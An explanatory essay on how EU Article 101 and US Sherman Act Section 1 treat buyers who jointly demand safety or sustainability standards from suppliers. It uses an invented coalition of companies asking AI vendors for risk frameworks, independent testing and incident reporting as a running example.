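# Competition law and joint buyer demands for sustainability or safety standards

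## The legal background and the example used throughout

Competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, keeps companies from replacing competition with private agreements. It is best known for cases against sellers who fix prices, but it also covers buyers. Companies that buy the same kind of product sometimes agree to set requirements for their suppliers, such as using no forced labour, sourcing timber from managed forests, or safety-testing machines before shipping them. Some also agree not to buy from suppliers that fall short. Even if the aim is good, the agreement falls within competition law because it joins companies that would otherwise decide separately whom to buy from.

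Lawyers call this a horizontal agreement, meaning one between companies at the same level of a market, such as rival buyers of the same input. Depending on its terms and the size of the group, a court or competition authority may treat it as a permitted common standard, lawful joint purchasing, or a group boycott. In joint purchasing, companies buy together or agree on purchase terms, and deal openly with suppliers as a group. A group boycott is an agreement among companies not to deal with a particular firm or class of firms.

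### Refusing alone and refusing together

A company acting alone may refuse to buy from almost any supplier for almost any reason. The US Supreme Court established this in 1919, in a case about the soap maker Colgate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, still quotes the Court's statement that a trader may use "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal".

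In its guide to group boycotts, the FTC answers a question from a purchasing manager whose supplier delivers late and ignores phone calls. The FTC says the manager may recommend dropping the supplier, even knowing that other companies have already done so, as long as the decision is not part of an agreement with competitors to stop dealing with it.

EU law reaches much the same result on different grounds. Article 101, the relevant treaty provision, applies only to coordination between companies, so it does not cover one company's own choice of supplier. In both systems the main exception concerns companies that already dominate a market, and US law extends it to companies attempting to monopolise one. The FTC gives the example of a dominant firm that refuses to deal with anyone who also deals with its competitors, in order to cut those competitors off from supplies or outlets.

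A refusal to buy from a supplier is different when several companies agree on it, because the agreement weakens two checks on a single company's refusal. A supplier that loses one customer can try the next, which may have other priorities or may like the price. And if a company turns down a good supplier for a poor reason, a rival can buy from that supplier and gain an advantage. Under an agreement, the supplier has fewer places to go, and no member of the group falls behind the others by being too strict.

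### What Article 101 and Section 1 prohibit

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and looser forms of coordination, if they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Several of the treaty's examples can apply to buyers as well as sellers, such as fixing purchase prices or other trading conditions, limiting technical development, and dividing up sources of supply.

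Section 1 of the U.S. *Sherman Act* (1890) prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw ordinary commerce, since every contract restrains somebody, so the U.S. Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Court restated how to identify them.

Each system can condemn an agreement quickly or examine it at length. In the EU, the quick way is to find a restriction by object, meaning an agreement that is harmful by its very nature, so the authority does not have to show that it harmed anyone. The European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition enforcer, sets out the test in its *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). The category is narrow. The authority must look at the agreement's content, objectives, and economic and legal context, and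 must find a sufficient degree of harm, based either on solid experience with similar agreements or on the agreement's own features. It may consider what the parties intended but does not have to prove it. A standard example is a secret agreement among buyers to fix the price each will pay a supplier.

If the authority cannot show a restriction by object, it must show a restriction by effect. It compares the market with how it would have looked without the agreement, and looks for an appreciable worsening, actual or likely, in price, output, quality, variety or innovation. The Commission normally regards an agreement between competitors as too minor to matter if their combined share is no more than 10% of any affected market. This exception does not cover restrictions by object.

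Under the per se rule, American courts condemn certain agreements without examining their effects or the reasons for them. They reserve this rule for practices that would "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". They judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* shows why the choice between the per se rule and the rule of reason matters. About 100 office-supply retailers ran a purchasing cooperative and expelled one member without an explanation or a hearing. The expelled retailer called this a group boycott and asked the courts to apply the per se rule. The Supreme Court declined, reasoning that buying together lets small retailers save on purchasing and warehousing. It said it could not presume that an expulsion harms competition unless the cooperative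 has market power or sole access to something that competitors need. The Court also acknowledged that the range of boycotts subject to the per se rule was "far from certain", and later courts have spent decades narrowing it.

The European and American categories match only roughly. No benefit can rescue an agreement that falls under the per se rule. A restriction by object can in principle still be lawful, because Article 101(3) exempts any restrictive agreement that meets four conditions:

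1. It improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. It contains no restriction that those gains do not require.
3. It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit. The European Commission counts as consumers the customers of the companies involved and any later purchasers, and they must at least come out no worse off.
4. It does not allow the companies to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

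An agreement that fails any of the four conditions in Article 101(3) is not exempt. The Commission weighs harm against benefit only under that provision, and rejects the idea that Article 101(1) contains its own rule of reason. The separation matters because, under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), whoever alleges a restriction must prove it, and the companies must then prove that they meet the four conditions. A group that claims its standard makes products safer will therefore need evidence.

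### Who enforces the rules, and with what sanctions

Companies in the EU have to judge for themselves whether an agreement that restricts competition meets the four conditions for exemption. The agreement is lawful from the day they make it if it meets the conditions and unlawful from that day if it doesn't, without any application or official decision. They may learn whether they judged correctly only when somebody challenges the agreement.

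The challenge can come from the Commission or a national competition authority, or arise in a national court. The Commission can order the companies to stop, make their offers to change binding, and fine each of them up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. An agreement that Article 101 prohibits is also void, so members of a buying group could not enforce its promises against one another in court.

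In practice the calculation usually stays below the 10% ceiling. The European Commission takes up to 30% of a company's annual sales of the product concerned, depending on how serious the infringement was, and multiplies that amount by the infringement's duration in years. For cartels the percentage starts at 15%, and the Commission adds a one-off sum of 15% to 25% of a year's sales. A cartel member with €100 million of relevant annual sales and three years of participation would face at least €60 million before any adjustment, made up of €45 million for the three years and a one-off €15 million.

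Companies that work through a trade association still risk fines. Where an association's infringement relates to its members' business, the Council of the European Union capped the fine at 10% of the combined turnover of all members active on the affected market. If the association cannot pay, the Commission can collect from the members, except those that never carried out the association's infringing decision and either did not know of it or actively distanced themselves from it before the investigation began.

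American enforcement is more varied, and private parties play a much larger part. Violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act is a felony, punishable by fines of up to $100 million for a company and by up to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. But the FTC notes that prosecutors typically limit criminal cases to intentional and clear violations, such as price fixing and bid rigging. For other conduct, the Justice Department can sue for an injunction, and the FTC can bring a case under its own statute, which covers everything the Sherman Act does.

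Corporate lawyers probably worry most about the sanction in section 4 of the U.S. Congress' *Clayton Act* of 1914, which lets anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation recover three times the damage, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. A vendor that proves $4 million in lost profits collects $12 million. State attorneys general can also claim triple damages on behalf of their residents. A company that only fears a loss can ask for an injunction under the U.S. Code's *Injunctive relief for private parties; exception; costs* (2024).

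These remedies make the refused supplier a likely opponent in the United States. It must also show antitrust injury, meaning harm that flows from reduced competition and not merely from lost sales.

### Buyer power

Much of the concern about joint buying is over buyer power, the ability of buyers, alone or together, to make suppliers accept worse terms than they would get in a competitive market. American writers often call it monopsony power. A small example with made-up figures shows how it arises.

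A supplier makes 1,000 units a year and sells 100 to each of ten buyers at €100 a unit. Materials and labour cost €60 a unit, and the plant costs €30,000 a year whether it runs or not. Revenue of €100,000 less costs of €90,000 leaves a profit of €10,000. One buyer now threatens to leave unless the supplier cuts its price to €70. The supplier can refuse, because it can sell those 100 units elsewhere at €95 and lose only €500.

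Suppose instead that the ten buyers negotiate as one, and that no other customers could buy the whole output. If the supplier refuses €70, it sells nothing and loses the €30,000 that the plant costs. If it accepts, it earns €10,000 above materials and labour, which reduces its loss to €20,000. It therefore accepts, but it has no reason to replace the plant when it wears out or to develop a better product.

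This is close to the harm that the European Commission describes. Strong joint buyers can discourage suppliers from investing and push them to cut quality or range, which eventually harms consumers. Such buyers can also shut out competing buyers by limiting their access to efficient suppliers. But buyers that compete hard with one another as sellers may pass their savings on. The Commission therefore looks at both the market where the group buys and any market where its members compete as sellers.

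The same arithmetic applies to demands unrelated to price. If one of the ten buyers, still paying €100, insists on an outside safety test that costs the supplier €8,000 a year, the supplier will refuse, because keeping that customer is worth only €500. If all ten insist, the supplier would lose the €40,000 it earns above materials and labour by refusing, so it pays for the test and keeps a profit of €2,000. Buyers who care about safety therefore have good reason to act together, since separately they may get nothing. The difficulty for the law is that the same leverage could also secure the ruinous price.

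A group's leverage depends on its size and on the supplier's alternatives. For joint purchasing, the Commission considers market power unlikely in most cases if the members' combined share is no more than 15% in both the purchasing market and the selling market. If either share is higher, the Commission makes no presumption and examines the arrangement more closely. Suppliers can have power too, especially when they sell something that buyers need and cannot easily replace. For example, an AI developer whose model is built into its customers' products can resist pressure that would ruin a smaller rival.

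### The example coalition

The example coalition is an invented group of twelve companies that use AI in their work. Together they buy 12% of the AI model services sold to businesses in their region. These services provide paid access to large models for jobs such as answering customers, drafting documents and writing code. Four of the companies are rival banks that together hold 18% of a retail banking market. The other eight come from different industries and do not compete for customers with one another or with the banks. No member is dominant in any market. In a variant, the coalition buys 35% of the AI model services and everything else stays the same.

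One of the two purchasing shares is above the Commission's 15% figure for joint purchasing, and the other is below it. The banks' 18% share is above the corresponding figure for selling markets, so even the smaller coalition could not rely on its size alone.

The members want every vendor of AI models to do three things. The vendor should publish a risk framework that sets out which serious harms its models might cause, how it measures them and what it will do if a model crosses a stated threshold. It should let an independent organisation test each new model before release. It should also report incidents, so that customers learn promptly when a model has caused harm or a safeguard has failed. Some vendors already do most of this. For others, particularly small ones, the outside testing would be a large new cost.

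The coalition might take any of four steps, each more binding than the one before:

1. **Sharing information on vendors.** Members tell one another what they know about each vendor's safety practices. Each still decides alone what to buy and from whom.
2. **Publishing a shared standard.** The coalition writes the three requirements down and makes them public, so that any vendor can see what it would have to do. No member has to apply the standard when it buys.
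3. **Promising to buy only from compliant vendors.** Each member commits itself to the others to refuse any vendor that does not meet the standard. A vendor that comes into line can sell to all twelve.
4. **Excluding a named vendor.** The members agree that none of them will buy from one particular company.

The question is which of these steps Article 101 and Section 1 each allow the coalition to take, and whether the answer depends on its share of purchases rising from 12% to 35% or on four of its members being rival banks.

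## When separate buying decisions become an agreement

If the members of the example coalition promise one another to buy only from compliant vendors, or to exclude a named one, they have plainly made an agreement. Sharing information and publishing a standard are harder to classify, because each member still chooses its own vendor. Suppose all twelve members then drop the same vendor within a month. They may have agreed to, or each may have reacted separately to the same incident report. A court must decide which happened before it considers any harm, because both Section 1 and Article 101 require joint conduct.

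### Inferring an agreement in US law

In *United States v. Colgate & Co* (1919), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer acting alone may announce its resale prices in advance and refuse to deal with retailers that do not follow them. *Resale Price Maintenance*, an early law review article, pointed out that buyers have the same freedom. A single AI customer may therefore publish its safety requirements and stop buying from any vendor that does not meet them.

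The same article quotes the Supreme Court's 1910 decision in Grenada Lumber, about lumber retailers who had agreed not to buy from wholesalers that sold directly to consumers. The Court accepted that any one of the retailers could lawfully have adopted this policy alone, but held that they broke the law by agreeing to adopt it together.

Few groups write down an unlawful agreement, so courts often have to infer one from what the companies did. The leading case is Interstate Circuit (1939). Two companies dominated the cinemas in several Texas cities. They dealt with eight distributors that supplied 75% of first-run films in the United States, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States*. The manager of the cinemas sent all eight distributors the same letter, which named every recipient. He wanted them to require cheaper cinemas, which showed films later,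 to charge at least 25 cents and stop running double bills. The distributors largely complied, but nobody produced direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another.

The US Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy all the same. Each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same request. A distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing the cheaper cinemas' business, while all eight could expect higher profits if they acted together. The Court also held it against the distributors that they did not call the executives who could have explained the decisions. Competitors conspire, the Court said, if they accept an invitation to join a plan that will necessarily restrain trade, knowing that it calls for joint action. So if an organiser emails all twelve coalition members asking them to leave a vendor by 1 March, and all twelve leave, they may be found to have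 conspired even if none of them replied. Records of each company's own reasons would help its defence, and advertisers accused of a boycott have relied on such evidence.

Similar behaviour alone is not enough to establish an agreement. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), telephone customers accused the large regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new competitors. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed at the outset because each company had its own reasons to behave as it did, and the complaint offered too few facts to make an agreement plausible. A plaintiff therefore also needs facts that suggest an agreement, such as suspicious contacts between the companies, or conduct that would make no sense for a company unless its rivals did the same.

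Buyers with good intentions want to act together because a buyer that insists on a costly safety test alone may get nothing. But a court can more easily infer that buyers acted together if each had little to gain by acting alone. A buyer can better rebut that inference if it can show that it feared liability for a vendor's failures, because it would then want the test whatever the others did.

### Concerted practices in EU law

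Under Article 101, companies make an agreement once they express a shared will to cooperate, whatever form it takes. A decision by an association of undertakings comes from a body, such as a trade association, through which companies of the same general type coordinate their conduct. Article 101 also covers concerted practices, in which companies stop short of an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation and act on the market as a result of their contact.

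Very little contact can turn separate buying decisions into an agreement. The European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) arose from a single meeting in June 2001, at which the five companies that owned the Dutch mobile networks discussed cutting the standard commission they paid dealers for signing up subscribers. The Dutch competition authority fined them. The case matters for buyers because the companies discussed a price they paid, not one they charged.

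The European Court of Justice held that an exchange between competitors has an anti-competitive object if it can remove uncertainty about what they intend to do, even if it does not directly affect consumer prices. The Court explained in its press release, *A single meeting between companies may constitute a concerted practice* (2009), that a single meeting may be enough for companies that want to coordinate on one point, while a complex cartel may require regular meetings. Courts presume that a company that stays in the market uses what it has heard, unless the company proves otherwise. The Court left it to the Dutch judges to decide whether this exchange had removed uncertainty.

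The presumption also applies to companies that only listen. If one bank in the coalition announces that it will leave its AI vendor in March, the other three cannot use their silence as a defence. The European Commission advises a company that hears such an announcement to object at once and ask for a change of subject. If the discussion continues, its representative should leave, make the reason obvious and have this recorded in the minutes.

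Companies may still watch their rivals and adapt. In the Wood Pulp case of 1993, the Court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the sole plausible explanation. US law has no separate category of concerted practice, so a plaintiff has to prove an agreement. That agreement may be merely to exchange information, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

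### Which information is sensitive

Buyers may discuss regulation, published technical standards and general safety problems. The risk comes from sharing information about their own dealings with suppliers, including prices, discounts, volumes, sources of supply and timing. If buyers who negotiate separately exchange their purchasing intentions, the Commission may treat the exchange itself as a buyer cartel, which is a restriction by object. The OECD describes such a cartel among car battery recyclers, who coordinated the prices they paid for scrap batteries, mainly by exchanging sensitive information, at the expense of scrap dealers.

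For the coalition, the line would fall roughly as follows.

| Subject | Usually harmless | Likely to be sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A vendor has published no risk framework | What a member will demand in its next negotiation |
| Price | A vendor's public price list | The discount a member obtained |
| Volume | Total spending on AI services in the region | How much a member plans to buy next year |
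| Renewal | Contracts in this market usually last two years | A member's contract ends on 30 June |
| Switching | Moving data between two systems takes months | A member intends to change vendor in March |

A renewal date shows when a customer can credibly threaten to leave. If members know one another's dates and intentions, they can time their demands so that a vendor risks losing several customers at once. A bank also has less reason to worry about giving up a good vendor if it knows its rival is leaving too.

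Old information is usually safer to share. In past cases the Commission has treated data on individual companies as historical once it was more than a year old, but the threshold depends on the market. Data may count as historical if its age is several times the average length of a contract. If contracts last two years, the price a member agreed last year is still current.

Totals and averages are also safer to share than individual figures, provided members cannot use them to work out another company's figures. Companies that need to process sensitive data can give it to an independent trustee, or to a "clean team" of employees who take no part in commercial decisions and keep the data confidential.

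### Databases on suppliers

A group can pool much information about suppliers without revealing its members' plans. The Commission considers that competitors may generally set up a database of suppliers that do or do not respect labour rights, pay living wages or use sustainable production processes. The database will normally fall outside Article 101 as long as it neither requires members to buy from particular suppliers nor forbids them to. Contributors should not identify their own current or future suppliers. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Setting a standard for sustainability guidance* (2023) found this position useful but cautious, with the Commission "hardly going out on a legal limb". The US Justice Department took a similarly relaxed view of a system for sharing factory audits.

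The Commission wrote this passage about sustainability, which may not cover every aspect of AI safety. That probably matters little at this stage, because the ordinary rules on information exchange lead to much the same result. The coalition could record which vendors publish risk frameworks, allow outside testing and report incidents without revealing what any member planned to buy.

Even public facts in such a database can become a problem if the organiser adds comments that signal a joint response, so an entry reading "no independent testing" is safer than one reading "members should avoid". Restricting access can also cause problems, because a database that covers much of a market can put companies that cannot use it at a disadvantage. If the coalition's four banks used the records to choose better vendors and refused access to a fifth bank, the fifth could have its own complaint. The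 Commission recommends fair, objective and transparent conditions of access, and accepts that users may have to pay a fee or contribute data.

American courts have been less forgiving of lists that single out suppliers for punishment. In Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Association (1914), retailers circulated the names of wholesalers that sold directly to consumers. The retailers had not expressly agreed to avoid these wholesalers and faced no penalty for dealing with them. The Supreme Court still inferred a conspiracy, because it saw no other purpose in regularly circulating the names. A neutral record of safety practices, covering good vendors as well as bad, is much easier to defend.

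### From a model clause to monitoring

If the coalition drafts and publishes a contract clause requiring vendors to let an independent organisation test each new model before release, its members have agreed on the wording, but each company remains free to ignore it. The Commission considers standard terms unlikely to restrict competition if any competitor may help draft them, anyone may use them, their use is voluntary, and they do not affect price. In one of the Commission's examples, electricity distributors' voluntary terms are unlikely to restrict competition even though they appear in about 80% of contracts with end-users.

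A recommendation to use the clause goes further, because the association is telling members how to buy. EU law can treat even a non-binding recommendation as a decision by an association. In the IAZ case (1983), a Belgian association of water suppliers recommended that its members check washing machines and dishwashers for a conformity label, which in practice only manufacturers and official importers could obtain. The European Court of Justice held that a recommendation falls under the prohibition if compliance with it appreciably influences competition.

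In the United States, membership of an association does not prove that a company agreed to everything the association recommended. A plaintiff needs evidence that the member knowingly took part. But rules that members must follow can be evidence of an agreement. In a 1930 opinion available on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court found that film distributors, which ran credit rules through local film boards, had used the boards to act together to stop certain people who bought cinemas from dealing freely.

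A public pledge can be an independent decision or part of an agreement. Colgate permits a company to choose its own policy and announce it. Twelve companies that publish identical pledges on the same morning will struggle to argue that they decided separately, and a pledge that takes effect only when the others sign is an agreement on its face. Publicity is no defence in the EU either. The Commission warns companies against announcing steps that depend on what competitors do, and gives the example of a chief executive who says on an earnings call that she would go along with any price increase her rivals announce.

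Monitoring is the hardest of these steps to reconcile with free choice. If the coalition names members that have not used the clause, or asks them to explain why, it is treating the clause as a commitment. The Commission believes that being able to spot deviations helps hold a cartel together, because members then know whom to punish. An anonymous count of contracts containing the clause is less dangerous, since it does not put pressure on any individual company.

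### Organisers that do not buy

A coalition's organiser can connect its members' decisions even if it buys no AI services itself, as may be the case with a charity, consultancy or trade association. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the organiser as the hub and the companies as the spokes. Interstate Circuit had this structure, since the cinema manager wrote to each distributor and the distributors apparently never spoke to one another. To condemn the spokes as a group, an American court also looks for a "rim", an agreement or understanding that links them.

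Under EU law, each participant's liability depends on what it knew. Suppose a bank tells the organiser that it will leave its vendor in March, and the organiser tells a rival bank. The first bank is liable if it agreed to or intended the disclosure, or if it could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. It is not liable if the organiser did not tell it about the disclosure and it had no reason to expect one. The rival is liable if it knew of the anti-competitive aim and meant to contribute to it. The organiser can also be liable, even though it does not trade in the market, if it meant to contribute to a plan that it knew about or could have foreseen.

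An organiser that collects safety documents from vendors and publishes them runs little of this risk. The risk rises if it also asks members what they will do with the documents and reports their answers.

### Buyers from different industries

The Commission treats two companies as actual competitors if they are active on the same product and geographic market. It treats them as potential competitors if one would probably enter the other's market within a short time, and this must be a realistic prospect, not just a theoretical one. On that basis, the coalition's four banks compete with each other for customers, but a bank and a hospital do not.

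Companies that do not compete as sellers may still compete as buyers. The Commission defines a purchasing market by starting from the supplier's alternatives, so a bank and a hospital are in the same purchasing market if an AI vendor can sell the same service to either. The Commission does not need to show that members of a buyer cartel also compete as sellers. American enforcers similarly treat companies that hire from the same pool of workers as competitors for labour, even if they sell entirely different things.

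A fair objection is that these buyers are only weak rivals, since a vendor can usually sell model access to a bank and a hospital at the same time, whereas a worker hired by one company is not available to another. The objection is weaker if computing capacity is short. It also does not help buyers who exchange the discounts they have negotiated, because the vendor then faces customers that know one another's terms.

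The mix of industries does reduce the risk to competition in the markets where members sell. If a hospital learns that a bank plans to double its use of AI in customer service, it gains no advantage in attracting patients. But a rival bank could infer from the same figure that a new service is coming, and adjust its own plans before customers see it. The four banks therefore need tighter limits on what they tell one another than the other eight members do, even when all twelve are in the same meeting.

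## Shared sustainability standards under the EU guidelines

Competitors do not break Article 101 merely by agreeing to follow a common standard. In chapter 9 of its 2023 guidelines (paragraphs 515 to 603), the European Commission explains which sustainability standards it considers safe, which need closer study and which amount to cartels. The guidelines, published in the Official Journal on 21 July, show how the Commission intends to apply the treaty but do not bind the courts.

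### What counts as a sustainability objective

The European Commission describes sustainable development as society's ability to use today's resources without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs. The concept covers economic, environmental and social development, and social development includes labour and human rights. The examples of sustainability objectives in paragraph 517 of the guidelines include tackling climate change, reducing pollution, limiting the overuse of natural resources, and protecting human rights, living incomes and animal welfare. Other examples are healthier diets, less food waste, and resilient infrastructure and innovation.

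About half of these have little to do with the environment. An agreement among chocolate makers to secure a living income for cocoa farmers therefore pursues a sustainability objective, just as an agreement to cut carbon emissions does. The UK's guidance of October 2023 covers only environmental agreements, as Colangelo noted in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* (2024). The Commission's list is open-ended, but it does not mention product safety, so the example coalition could not assume that its requirements qualify.

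Under paragraph 521 of the guidelines, companies cannot escape the Article 101(1) prohibition simply by referring to a sustainability objective. Some restrictions do fall outside Article 101(1) because of their purpose. In the Wouters case (2002), the European Court of Justice allowed a Dutch bar association to ban partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the restriction was inherent in a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. But Little, Berg and colleagues (2023), in *The European Commission's new Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, conclude that the Commission will not apply the Wouters reasoning to sustainability agreements generally.

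### Agreements outside Article 101(1)

In paragraphs 528 to 531, the European Commission describes four kinds of agreement that generally fall outside Article 101(1). These include the supplier database that neither requires nor forbids purchases, and agreements between rival companies about their internal conduct, such as removing single-use plastics from their offices or printing fewer documents. Rivals may also run joint campaigns to make customers aware of the environmental impact of what they buy, as long as they do not jointly advertise particular products.

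Competitors may also agree to comply with a binding international treaty that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced. This kind of agreement matters most to buyers who want to refuse certain suppliers. The treaty's requirement must be sufficiently precise, such as a ban on child labour or on logging certain tropical woods. The agreement must oblige the companies, their suppliers or their distributors to comply, and compliance must be its only aim.

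If a treaty bans the logging of a tree species but a signatory does not police its forests, furniture makers may agree to keep that wood out of the EU. The Commission sets no limit on their combined market share. They would lose this protection if they also agreed on a minimum price for legal timber. A treaty that merely encouraged governments to promote responsible forestry would probably be too vague to protect such an agreement.

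The Commission added this category after consulting on a draft. In *The New Sustainability Chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), the lawyer Martin Gassler compares the category to a passage in earlier Dutch draft guidelines but thinks it may reach further because it is not limited to standards for doing business outside Europe.

### Environmental cooperation that became a cartel

A sustainability standard restricts competition by object if companies use it to disguise price fixing, market sharing, or limits on output, quality or innovation. The European Commission gives three more specific examples in paragraph 548: competitors agreeing on how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers, agreeing to put direct pressure on other competitors to stop marketing products that fall short of it, and agreeing to develop their technology only as far as the law requires. The second example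 would apply if the coalition's four banks together pressed a fifth to withdraw a service built on a non-compliant AI model.

The laundry detergent decision of April 2011 shows how legitimate environmental cooperation can lead to an agreement on price. Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel took part in a trade association's programme to use less powder in each wash and less packaging. While carrying it out, they agreed not to lower their prices when they made the packs smaller, and later agreed on price increases. The Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315.2 million. Henkel was not fined because it had revealed the cartel.

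The environmental programme did not require an agreement on price. Concentrated detergent is cheaper to pack, ship and store, and competing sellers would normally pass at least some of that saving on to customers. In its guidelines, the European Commission still uses an agreement to sell concentrated detergent in smaller bottles as an example of cooperation that can benefit consumers.

The car emissions decision of July 2021 concerned regular technical meetings between Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. The collusion lasted from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). Colangelo explains that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but colluded to avoid competing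 on it. Although the collusion did not involve prices, the Commission classed it as a restriction by object because it limited technical development.

Volkswagen agreed to pay about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to Euronews' *EU fines German car makers €875 million for colluding* (2021). Daimler paid nothing because it had disclosed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had found that collusion on technical development was a cartel, and it reduced the fines by 20%, according to Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case*. The finding did not depend on whether the cars met the legal emission limits, which the Commission did not decide, according to the press release reproduced in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

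The Commission also told the carmakers that it had no concerns about them standardising the filler neck for AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the liquid or jointly developing software to control the dose. This cooperation helped the system work and left each company free to clean exhaust as thoroughly as it could.

Colangelo cites the economist Jean Tirole, who argues that environment ministries, rather than a competition authority, should have enforced the EU's environmental standards in this case. In his view, the Commission was making up for failing regulation, although its job was to protect consumers and the cartel had benefited them. The Commission answers that competition on cleaner technology helps to achieve environmental goals. That is persuasive here, since the technology already existed and the companies agreed not to make full use of it.

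### When a real aim requires a study of effects

An agreement that looks harmful at first may still not be classed as a restriction by object. Under paragraph 534, the companies must substantiate that their main object is to pursue a sustainability objective. If this casts reasonable doubt on whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the European Commission will assess the agreement's effects. The Commission adds in a footnote that the pursuit of the objective should not be uncertain. A system for monitoring compliance helps the companies' case, presumably because a group using sustainability only as a cover would have little reason to pay for one.

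If soft-drink makers agree to stop using a type of hard-to-recycle plastic bottle, consumers have less choice, and an authority may suspect that the makers really want to withdraw their cheapest products. The makers could respond with the research behind the plan, minutes of discussions about recycling and reports from an independent monitor. But if the minutes also record an agreement to raise prices by five cents, the research will not help them, because paragraph 534 does not protect disguised price-fixing.

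Companies that raise enough doubt may still lose once the authority has studied the effects. Even then, they can try to show that they meet the four conditions for exemption.

### The six conditions of the soft safe harbour

Chapter 9 gives its most detailed advice on sustainability standardisation agreements, in which competitors adopt a common standard for products or processes. They may agree, for example, to phase out a polluting material, harmonise packaging or give farm animals more space. The standard can be a label, a code of conduct or a scheme run by a charity, as long as competitors take part. An agreement to limit the members' output of the products concerned does not qualify.

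Under the soft safe harbour in paragraph 549, the European Commission considers a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if it meets all six of the following conditions.

First, the members must develop the standard transparently and let all interested competitors take part. In its chapter on technical standards, the European Commission says that outsiders should be able to learn about planned, current and completed work in good time. A trade association that announces its plans and opens its working group to every company in the industry should meet this condition, but three market leaders who write the standard in private and then publish it do not. For a group of buyers, the competitors are mainly other buyers, although suppliers may bear much of the cost. The Commission wants technical standards to be open to competitors in every market they affect, so a cautious group would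 invite suppliers too.

Second, the standard must not oblige outsiders to comply, directly or indirectly. They must remain free to sell products that meet the law but not the standard. Fruit traders who create a fair-trade label meet this condition if other traders can still sell fruit without it. They would break it if they persuaded the main wholesale markets to refuse all unlabelled fruit. Large buyers who promise one another to refuse non-compliant suppliers may also come close to imposing an indirect obligation. The Commission assesses such promises mainly under its rules on joint purchasing.

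Third, the standard may bind its members, but they must remain free to go beyond it. Pig farmers may commit to giving each animal at least 20% more space than the law requires, but they cannot agree that none of them will offer 40%. Kluwer Competition Law Blog called the permission for binding minimum standards "a step change" for companies. For technical standards, by contrast, the Commission believes that binding members to make only compliant products significantly increases the risk to competition.

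The economist Maarten Pieter Schinkel objected to this condition during the public consultation, arguing, as Colangelo reports, that the freedom to exceed a standard does not ensure that any company will. Companies that agree on a low standard all save money if everyone keeps to it, so one that went further would be defecting, much like a cartel member that cuts its price. Schinkel's objection is strongest where improvements are expensive and customers will not pay much for them, which is also where companies are most likely to say they need an agreement. An authority could test his suspicion by checking whether any member has gone beyond the standard.

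Fourth, members may exchange commercially sensitive information only if it is objectively necessary and proportionate for developing, implementing, adopting or changing the standard. Retailers who want banana workers to earn a living wage may need to discuss how to calculate that wage, but they do not need to know what their rivals pay for bananas. Germany's competition authority had no concerns about such an initiative in 2022. According to Colangelo, the retailers did not exchange information on purchase prices, other costs, production volumes or margins, and did not introduce binding minimum prices or surcharges. That year, the authority objected to a plan to finance changes in dairy farming through a mandatory surcharge on milk, which it considered price fixing.

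Fifth, companies, including those that did not help to write the standard, must have effective and non-discriminatory access to it once it is finished. In the Commission's example of a fair-trade fruit label, the charity that runs the scheme publishes the requirements for joining and its monitoring methods and results. A scheme would break this condition if it refused the label to a newcomer that met all the requirements, or charged newcomers much more than founders for the same checks.

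The sixth condition is met if the standard does not significantly raise the price or reduce the quality of the products concerned, or if the members' combined share is no more than 20% of any market the standard affects.

The European Commission does not define a significant price rise beyond saying that it depends on the product and the market. In one of its examples, all the breakfast cereal producers in a market agree to limit excess packaging in their boxes to 3%, down from about 15%. Packaging makes up 6% of the wholesale price, and its cost falls by about 10%, so the wholesale price falls by around 0.5%. The standard meets the sixth condition even though it covers the whole market.

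In another example, companies that sell 85% of clothing in the EU agree to sell only clothes whose makers respect minimum wage standards. Wages rise by 20%. Since wages make up about 30% of the cost of producing a cotton shirt, the shirt costs at most 6% more at the factory. The companies then add 200% to 300% to the purchase price to cover transport, other costs and their margin, so the shop price rises by at most 1.5% to 2%. The Commission concludes that the agreement is unlikely to harm the companies' customers appreciably and does not fall under Article 101(1).

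The clothing example is encouraging for buyers whose standard affects a small part of their costs. Suppose a safety test adds €8 to an input that costs €100, and this input accounts for 5% of the cost of what the buyers sell. The input becomes 8% more expensive, but the buyers' costs rise by only 0.4%. If the buyers are the final users, the 8% increase matters more.

The 20% alternative requires no evidence about prices, but companies must count all their sales in the market. If traders sell 30% of all pineapples and only a tenth of those carry the shared label, their share is still 30%. The Commission looks at purchasing markets as well as selling markets. The example coalition's 12% share of AI purchases and its banks' 18% share of retail banking would both be low enough. If its purchasing share were 35%, it would have to show that its standard did not significantly raise prices or reduce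 quality.

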